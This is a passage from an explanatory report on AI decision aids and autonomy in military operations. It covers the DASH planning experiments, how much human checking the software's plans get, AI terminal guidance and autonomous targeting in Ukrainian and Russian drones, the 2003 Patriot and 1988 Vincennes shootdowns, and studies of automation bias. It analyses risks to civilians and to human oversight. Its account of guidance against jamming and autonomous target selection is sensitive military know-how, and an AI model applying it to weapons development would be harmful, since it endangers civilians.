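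Civilian harm may not have counted at all when the plans were judged. DefenseScoop's account of DASH-2 lists risk to civilians among the factors that battle managers consider when they choose a weapon. But the Air Force did not mention civilian harm in its calls for proposals for DASH-2, reproduced in SamSearch's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), and for DASH-3, reproduced by BidNet Direct. It said it would measure missed decisions, speed, errors, the operator's confidence and the software's qualities. The judges may have rejected dangerous plans under the rules of engagement, which limited the recommendations in DASH-1. But no published DASH result gives the number of civilians the proposed attacks would have endangered, so a 97 per cent viability rate is no evidence that the software's plans were safer for civilians.

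The comparison also sets software against people, although the Air Force wants them to work together. It would be more useful to measure what share of the plans that operators approved after seeing the software's list were good. The team would do better than the software alone if operators caught the 3 per cent of its plans that were bad, but worse if they rejected good plans in favour of their own.

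### Longer chains in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions from the earlier experiments. The software identified what action to take, matched weapons to it and built full plans, using a different company's program at each stage. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Ohlund saw a significant acceleration in early trends, but that the data were still being analysed. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time, though the team had also had another week of practice by then. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the developers sat behind the operators and changed the software as they received feedback, and the number and quality of the plans rose in the second week.

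When programs work in a chain, a mistake by one carries over into the next. If each of the three programs were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, about 91 per cent of the final plans would be free of error. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 steps had the same accuracy, the figure would fall to 67 per cent. People could catch mistakes between steps, but checking the intermediate results would use up some of the time that the software saved.

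In a further DASH in July 2026, organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and gave the crew, led by a member of the Space Force, problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the software freed up operators' attention, but does not give the share of plans that were viable. Changing the rules is a valuable test because a plan that was lawful when the software started its search may be forbidden by the time a person reads it.

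### Ten plans every eight seconds

At the speed of DASH-2, software that ran continuously would produce 75 plans a minute, or 4,500 an hour. A person who spent two minutes on each plan could check 30 an hour, so checking them all would take 150 people.

Two of the DASH-2 companies produced more than 6,000 plans in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. At two minutes each, one person would need more than 200 hours to check them all. Nobody would ask for plans at that rate all day, but even on a single problem, if the operator reads only the top plan, the software has ruled out the rest without anyone seeing them.

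The time saved on a single problem depends on how many of the listed plans the person reads. The table adds two minutes of checking per plan to the software's 8 seconds and compares the total with the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans themselves.

| What the person checks | Total time | Compared with 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 seconds | 120 times as fast |
| The top plan | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 7.5 times as fast |
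| The top three | 6 minutes 8 seconds | 2.6 times as fast |
| All ten | 20 minutes 8 seconds | A quarter slower |

Most of the advertised speed therefore comes from not checking the plans. Reading the top three is a reasonable compromise if they fail for different reasons. If each plan is 70 per cent likely to be valid and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is valid. But if all three rely on infrared-guided missiles and the data leave out the weather, all three will fail on a cloudy day.

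A second program could check all 4,500 plans against fuel limits, airspace restrictions and the no-strike list. This would remove many bad plans before a person saw them, but only those that broke a written rule. Software can also group similar plans so that a person reviews one from each group. In its call for DASH-3, the Air Force expected more plans than manual analysis could handle, and suggested displaying them as a network of linked options. It is still unclear which display helps people find a bad plan fastest.

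The problem grows when software produces plans without being asked. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight, because such systems leave less time to intervene and give the operator more to supervise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that standard methods assume a fairly stable system. An agent that remembers earlier runs can behave differently a week later without a software update, so a viability rate from a two-week experiment may soon be out of date.

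### Choosing from a list

However good its plans are, the software proposes only ways to achieve the goal it was given. If the goal is "destroy the launcher", every plan for the farmhouse will be an attack. If the goal is "stop rockets from hitting the town", the list could include watching the lorry until it reaches an open road, blocking the road or moving people into shelters. An operator who picks the best of ten attacks has made a real choice, but whoever wrote the goal had already excluded the other options. The task in DASH-2 started from the assumption that the target should be destroyed.

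People also learn from making a plan. A crew that has spent 16 minutes on one may know that the northern route was ruled out because of fuel and that the second fighter could be ready in half an hour. If the lorry moves, knowing this helps them adapt. Someone who chose the plan from a screen may have to go back to the software for a new list. The DASH experiments measured speed and errors, but their published results do not show whether crews who chose from a list coped worse when a plan failed.

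*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, an older US Army tool that left the main idea of the plan to people. A commander sketched the operation in 2 to 20 broad tasks. In about 20 seconds, the software expanded the sketch into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, timings, expected losses and likely enemy reactions. The user then spent 5 to 30 minutes revising the result. Without the tool, three or four staff officers typically needed two to eight hours for this work.

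Kott and colleagues rejected methods that would generate the strategy automatically, because the plan had to follow the commander's concept. They report that planners using CADET worked much faster than a human staff and produced plans of comparable quality. But the result depended heavily on the commander's sketch, and although CADET could show that a bad idea was not feasible, it would not propose a better one.

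A long list can help most with this weakness, because people also leave things out. A crew that knows only its own aircraft limits the options it considers, usually without noticing. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane, the RC-135. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger had not been trained to make full use of other services' equipment, so the software could suggest options he would have missed.

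This benefit depends on how much the options differ. A commander learns little from ten versions of the same missile attack, but can compare the risks of different choices if the list includes using a satellite, delaying the strike and not striking at all. If one plan is faster and another is safer, ranking one above the other also puts speed ahead of safety or the reverse, which the commander may want to decide. For DASH-2, the Air Force asked for a partial ranking, which can leave such plans unranked relative to each other, and wanted the software to show uncertainties, gaps and conflicts.

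Commanders could keep more control over how the problem is framed by stating the goal and the outcomes they will not accept before the software searches for plans, and by always asking for at least one plan without an attack. The software could also list each plan's assumptions. At the farmhouse, the crew could have rejected the infrared missile in seconds if "assumes clear sky" had appeared beside it.

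## Split-second decisions: what the machine does alone

Reading even one proposed plan takes a couple of minutes, but other decisions in a drone operation must be made within a few seconds or less, and software usually makes them without human approval. Flying decisions keep the aircraft in formation and clear of the ground and other aircraft. Attack execution means steering a weapon onto a target that somebody has already chosen, which many small drones now do with terminal guidance. Target selection means deciding which vehicle, building or person to attack. People call a drone "autonomous" if it does any of these, so a news report about an autonomous drone may be describing one that flies in formation or one that selects its own targets.

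### Flying, hitting and choosing

Few people object to software flying the aircraft. Two jets flying head-on at 250 metres a second each close a one-kilometre gap in two seconds. A pilot on another continent, who sees the video late because it comes by satellite, cannot prevent the collision. Even the F-16, a crewed fighter, has software that takes the controls and pulls up if the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot, perhaps unconscious, has not reacted.

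Everyone agrees on the right outcome in these cases, and engineers can rehearse them thousands of times in simulation and measure every near miss in metres. The work can still be hard. Trevithick notes that the US Marine Corps has yet to ensure that wingman drones do not hit the crewed aircraft they fly with.

Choosing a target is different, because video alone may not show whether the two men behind the farmhouse lorry are fighters. Engineers can measure how often a detector finds lorries, but they cannot measure in the same way how often its choices are lawful, because two lawyers may disagree about a case even when they have all the facts. A mistake can also kill somebody who has no part in the war.

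Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons without humans in the loop, because these would leave robots to interpret international law. Some experts respond that future weapons should be required to have AI, since a drone that examines its target before striking is safer than a bomb or shell that hits whatever is there.

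Whether a drone that attacks only military lorries spares lives depends on what it replaces. It may well do so if the alternative is unguided shells fired into a village, but it may not if the alternative is a pilot who would have waited until a bus had passed. And because such drones are cheap and need no pilot, an army may use them where it would not otherwise have attacked.

### Why jamming pushed Ukraine towards terminal guidance

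A small attack drone normally depends on two radio signals, one that carries the pilot's commands and one that carries video back. Jammers drown both in noise. The link often fails near the end of the flight, because the drone drops behind trees and buildings as it dives at its target and may get closer to the enemy's jammers. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024 to early 2025, called standard drones "highly susceptible" to jamming (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

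Some drones avoid jamming by unrolling an optical fibre behind them, which gives a jammer no signal to attack and lets the pilot see the target until impact. Vivdych (2026, *20% to 70%*) reports that these make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. But the fibre limits how far a drone can fly, and it can snag.

The other answer is terminal guidance, which lets the drone reach a target the pilot has marked on the screen even if the link fails. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry describes a similar system for long-range drones. When satellite navigation fails, the drones compare the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, and onboard software takes over from manual control for the final approach.

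The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Carey, argues that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war has undermined all three. Carey writes that the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. Fibre-optic drones are an exception, as Carey concedes, and a large one if the National Guard's figure is typical of other units.

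### How many drones, and how many hits

Terminal guidance spread quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in March 2025. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and a former adviser to Kyiv, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have it. According to Axe, short-range quadcopters became the first to use it on a large scale in 2025. Winged drones followed in 2026, and since the spring they have attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

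The most concrete figure for 2026 covers only one model, the Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres and software that detects and tracks targets. A defence source confirmed to Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is a lot for a mid-range drone, but Ukraine builds millions of short-range drones a year. The Hornet figure does not show how many of those short-range drones have guidance, or how many targets the Hornets hit.

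The best-known hit rates come from Bondar, who wrote in March 2025 that software which flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. But an unnamed Ukrainian official had told Reuters in 2024 that manually flown drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Reaching 70–80 per cent would multiply the hit rate by at least 3.5 from Bondar's starting figure, but by between 1.4 and 2.7 from the official's.

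Jamming varies along the front, so both starting figures could be right. A fair test would have the same pilots fly both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. Until somebody publishes such a test, it is reasonable to believe that guidance helps a great deal, but not to rely on any particular multiple.

A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the pilot marked the right target. Suppose 5 per cent of marked targets are mistakes. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, 1,000 drones would hit about 7 wrong targets and 143 right ones. At 75 per cent, they would hit about 37 wrong targets and 713 right ones. The share of mistakes stays the same, but the number of wrong targets hit rises about fivefold because the drones now hit most of what pilots mark, where they used to miss most of it.

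### Twenty seconds

Imagine a small one-way drone attacking the farmhouse lorry at 30 metres a second. The pilot marks the lorry, and the link fails when the drone is 600 metres from it.

Time alone = distance ÷ speed = 600 ÷ 30 = 20 seconds

A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 28 metres in 20 seconds. Anyone within 28 metres of the lorry when the video stopped could be next to it when the drone hits. A circle of that radius around the lorry covers nearly 2,500 square metres, about a third of a football pitch, and includes the farmhouse.

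The pilot decided to attack the lorry as it looked at that moment, with only two men nearby. The software carries out part of that decision by following the lorry. If a child then comes out of the house, or the men put up their hands, software that only tracks the lorry will not react. The pilot also had to decide from a poor view, since a lorry looks only a twelfth as wide from 600 metres as from 50.

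With a working link, the pilot could have kept watching. If noticing a child and turning the drone away takes two seconds, the pilot could have called off the attack as late as 60 metres from the lorry, instead of 600.

Armies have long accepted gaps of this kind. An artillery shell can fly for half a minute or more, and nobody can call it back. But a shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone follows its target. If the lorry drives off at 50 kilometres an hour, it covers about 280 metres in 20 seconds and may lead the drone from an empty road into a village.

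The gap grows with the distance at which a person last sees the target. The first three rows of the table cover the range Bondar gives for terminal guidance. The last row is for a drone that flies 40 kilometres without a link and searches for a target when it arrives.

| Distance when a person last sees the scene | Time alone | Distance a person walks | Distance a lorry drives at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
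| 100 metres | 3 seconds | 5 metres | 46 metres |
| 600 metres | 20 seconds | 28 metres | 280 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 33 seconds | 47 metres | 460 metres |
| 40 kilometres | 22 minutes | 1.9 kilometres | 19 kilometres |

The pilot's judgement of the scene is probably still right after three seconds, but after 22 minutes the people and vehicles there may all be different. Whoever launched the drone can only have judged what is usually there. Some proposals would therefore have commanders limit the area and time of such attacks before launch.

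### Drones that choose their own targets

In 2025 people still chose the targets in most reported uses of AI drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI in Ukrainian systems helped with single functions, such as recognising or following a target, but typically did not find, select and attack one by itself.

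The best-documented exception happened on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Kramer, people had programmed a small Russian drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Experts and Ukrainian officials told Kramer that once it got close, the drone selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Bondar said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of targeting system killing civilians.

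Reporters photographed small Nvidia computers inside two other drones recovered in the city, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The rest of the evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators and officials, who said that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that a group of about six transmitted no radio signals, and that the unencrypted software showed which objects the drones had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

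The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone at the end of its flight. But a drone flying to programmed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and it could use the same computer to navigate. The main evidence that this drone picked out the tanks by itself is therefore its software, which only one side in the war is known to have examined. If it did, the machine chose a tank at a petrol station that people had selected. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its tests at recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as fuel pumps.

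Two CSIS assessments of another Russian drone, the V2U, seem to conflict. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat, because Ukrainian analysts found that the V2U lacked the parts an operator would need to control it and had enough computing power to choose targets. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The first may count a drone as fully autonomous if it selects its own target on a single flight, while the second requires more. In December, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv, and that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator.

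Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were also testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, AI that selects targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, according to Meduza. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, has described an earlier trial near Chasiv Yar in 2024, in which ten drones cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without a human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this account. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement.

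Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said their Bumblebee drones could pick out a target and attack it with or without a pilot, according to *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The same model may therefore leave the choice to a person on one flight and to software on the next.

It can also be unclear whether the pilot or the machine is choosing the target while the pilot is still in control. Мартищенко's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes someone delighted that AI detects a target a kilometre away and puts a box on it when the person may not see it at all. A pilot who accepts such a box has formally chosen the target but may not know what is in it.

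Automation is most advanced against uncrewed targets. Ukrainian officials said in June that a system for shooting down Shahed attack drones automates 95 per cent of the interception (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*). The figure does not show which decisions make up the other 5 per cent. Destroying a drone raises few of the legal questions that killing people does, but wreckage can still fall on people, and the software must not mistake a crewed aircraft for a Shahed.

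In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), an expert on weapons technology, considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will share a battlefield within a few years. He worries that armies will then stop relying on people to decide what force is proportionate and how to spare civilians. An army that already uses drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator is closer to letting them start one.

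### One pilot, several jets

A fighter pilot who directs collaborative combat aircraft is more likely to run short of attention than of a radio link.

When the pilot orders a drone to search a valley for missile launchers, the drone works out its own route, speed and distance from the other drones. The pilot also hands over part of the target selection, because the drone's software decides what looks enough like a launcher to report. According to Small Wars Journal, the programme builds legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start and leaves the final decision to use force to a person.

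Trevithick reports that F-22 pilots will be the first to control the drones from the air, and that designers have so far concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. The Air Force has yet to settle on the number of drones per fighter, but the proposed range is three to eight. Suppose each drone needs one decision a minute and each decision takes ten seconds. Three drones would take up 30 seconds of the pilot's time every minute, and eight would need 80. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, three drones would use up the other half, and eight would leave less than four seconds for each decision.

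Lieutenant General Cropsey warned of this overload at a conference on 1 December 2026. He said that deciding "where to point, what to shoot" had to become largely intuitive for the person in the battle, and cited the smartphone as a model because it is complex inside but simple to use.

A missile launch is hard to undo, unlike most wrong taps on a phone. A simple display also hides information by design, and a pilot with four seconds to decide has no time to look for it. The obvious way to reduce the pilot's workload is to have the drones request fewer decisions, which does little harm when the decisions concern fuel or formation. But decisions about targets take the longest, so a busy pilot would save the most time on those by accepting whatever the software recommends.

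### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence crews have worked with fast automation for decades. The Patriot, for example, is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its radar tracks flying objects, and its software classifies them by how they fly. The system can fire automatically or wait for an operator.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to base, which a battery in Kuwait destroyed on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired.

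The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, so its crew lacked the wider airspace picture that might have shown them a friendly jet. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when it changed course.

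On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation found that the unit had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile.

The *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight with confirmed success and one with probable success. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The launcher detector has the same problem with rare targets.

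The board explained that operating the system largely automatically suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews never faced. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. A person who has one minute and sees only the symbol the software has assigned can do little more than accept it. In the Tornado case, the operators lacked a second source of information.

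### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft and guided the missiles, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

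Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Tapes from the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed. According to Fogarty, Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the fight with the gunboats.

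Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably distorted how the crew read its data. One operator had picked up a military identification code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and linked it to the airliner. Fogarty found that a colleague then seemed to unconsciously fit new information to the expectation of an attack, which the report called "scenario fulfillment".

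Other writers give the system a larger share of the blame. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, in *Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), point to the track number the crew used to refer to the airliner. The Vincennes first gave the airliner one number, but the system then replaced that number with the one another ship was using and assigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

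The display could also have made a climb hard to notice. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so somebody had to compare successive altitude figures on a smaller display to see whether the aircraft was going up or down. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed most of Fogarty's findings but recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

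The tapes record what the radar measured but not which number each person had in mind or which figures they read, so the dispute may never be settled. The two explanations could both be true, because a crew that expected an attack would have had less reason to question a report that the aircraft was descending. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

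## Operator trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label from its software, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data. Either mistake could happen at the farmhouse, where the software labels the lorry a missile launcher and the sensor operator thinks it is a drilling rig. The outcome depends partly on how often each of them is right and partly on what the operator does when they disagree. Researchers have tested how students, cadets, drone operators and fighter pilots respond to such disagreements.

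### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a label without checking it. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, use a standard definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. An operator may distrust the launcher detector and still accept its label because there is no time to do anything else, or trust it fully and check anyway because the rules require it.

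Operators have calibrated trust when they rely on a system as much as its actual accuracy in the situation warrants. They might be right to rely heavily on a detector over a desert road at noon, but very little on the same detector over a wooded valley under cloud.

Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system did not flag it. According to Mator and Piper, people who trust a system too much lose track of the situation and respond poorly when they have to take over.

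Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, give the example of US Army operators who land their Shadow drones by hand even though the drone's automatic landing is highly reliable. Landing by hand requires a complex checklist and is prone to error.

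One bad outcome does not prove automation bias or algorithm aversion. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and an operator follows it the one time it is wrong, the operator may still have relied on it as much as they should. To diagnose automation bias, researchers need to know how accurate the system is, how accurate the operator would be alone, and how often the operator defers to the system.

### The accuracy of the team

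These quantities fit into one formula. Suppose the question has two possible answers, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher". The person answers first, then sees the machine's answer, and may switch. If the person's errors and the machine's are independent, the team's accuracy is:

Team accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − w) + (1 − h)mr

Here h is the person's accuracy when working alone and m is the machine's. When the two disagree, w is how often the person switches to a wrong answer from the machine, and r is how often they switch to a right one. The term hm covers cases in which both are right. The middle term covers cases in which the machine is wrong and the person keeps the right answer, and the last term covers cases in which the person is wrong and switches to the machine's right answer. If both are wrong, they agree, so nothing prompts the person to look again.

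Suppose a person is right 72 per cent of the time and switches to the machine's answer in 58.3 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the machine is right. If the machine only flips a coin, both are right in 36.0 per cent of cases, the person is right and doesn't switch in 15.0 per cent, and the person switches from a wrong answer to a right one in 8.2 per cent. The team is therefore right about 59 per cent of the time, which is worse than the person alone. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the team is right about 82 per cent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

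When both switching rates have the same value, s, the formula becomes much simpler:

Team accuracy = h + s(m − h)

The team's accuracy then always falls between the person's and the machine's. The team can beat both only if the person switches to right advice sufficiently more often than to wrong advice. The table shows this for the same person, who is right 72 per cent of the time.

| What the person does in a disagreement | Coin-flip machine | 90% accurate machine |
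|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 72% | 72% |
| Switches 58.3% of the time, to right and wrong advice alike | 59% | 82% |
| Always switches | 50% | 90% |
| Switches to 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 77% | 93% |

A person who cannot tell good advice from bad should follow a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time every time, not nine times in ten. But someone who always follows the machine adds nothing to its accuracy. A person's approval is a safeguard only if they can recognise some of the machine's mistakes, as in the bottom row. In that case, even a machine that is right only half the time helps a little, because each disagreement prompts the person to look again.

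Experiments on face matching suggest that people often misjudge when to rely on an automated system. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was more than 90.5 per cent accurate, people did better with it than without it. But the team never did as well as the system alone, because people overturned some of its correct decisions and left its errors uncorrected.

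Shared errors limit what even an excellent operator can add. If the person is right 72 per cent of the time, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases. An operator who always knew which of the two was right would then bring the team to about 97 per cent. If the machine fails only on pictures that the person also gets wrong, the ceiling is 90 per cent. The formula also gives all mistakes the same weight, although destroying a family's lorry is a different kind of mistake from letting a launcher escape.

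### Random advice in a simulated drone war

The figures of 72 and 58.3 per cent come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a study of how readily people give way to worthless advice. Participants took charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

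After the participant answered, a robot gave its own assessment, which disagreed at random in half the rounds. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot's introduction also included a warning that the robot could be wrong and that the decision was the participant's.

The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8 per cent. They almost never changed their minds when it agreed. The results were the same whether the robot was life-sized and in the room or appeared on a screen.

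Holbrook and colleagues repeated the task online with 423 people, who reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some participants worked with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, without speech or gestures during the task. They still reversed 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 67.9 per cent with a humanoid, so a less human-looking interface would not have prevented this deference.

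In the laboratory, participants who disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch if their first answer had been wrong. If they had switched equally often from right and wrong answers, their accuracy in these disagreements would have dropped to about 46 per cent instead of 53.8. The researchers found this pattern in both experiments using a statistical model, although it does not appear in the averages from the online experiment. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

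Uncertainty played a large part in whether participants deferred to the robot. Laboratory participants who stood by their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It is reasonable to defer to a partner you believe is better at the task, but these participants were mistaken about the robot, whose answers were random. Nobody told them after each round who had been right.

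The participants were not military operators, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that remembering a symbol does not resemble real target identification. A Reaper crew can usually look at a target again, so the study is better evidence about people who cannot check an answer than about drone crews in general.

### Cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China, on a task they could solve from a picture alone. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

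People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI could leave them more prone to automation bias than no training.

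In the study published in 2026, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Each person did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

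The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which people could verify the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of trials and civilians in 18.2 per cent, according to the researchers' model. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of all trials, by the study's count.

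Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, and that whatever protected them from automation bias did not reduce their aversion to good advice. The first conclusion has reasonable support, but the second rests on a doubtful measure. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and they acknowledge that this cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

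A bigger problem is that the 45 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often people turned down help they needed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice was right in roughly 258 of the 516, and the study records 229 rejections. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these trials they probably already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

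The comparison of how civilians and cadets responded to wrong advice has limits. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The civilians' practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses nothing on average by following random advice, so some of the civilians' apparent bias may have been harmless. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this adjustment cannot rule out the effect of other differences between them. The cadets were also volunteers.

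The experiment also did not test errors of omission, because every AI recommendation concerned an aircraft that the participant was already examining. In drone operations, the crew risks never looking at the one launcher in 20 that the detector fails to flag.

The cadets also illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. Cadets and civilians reported almost identical trust in AI on a questionnaire, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference that a force measuring only attitudes would have missed.

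### Why the results differ

Holbrook's participants deferred to the AI in more than half of all disagreements, while the cadets followed about one in twelve pieces of wrong advice. Part of this gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figure also includes trials in which a cadet had already chosen the AI's wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

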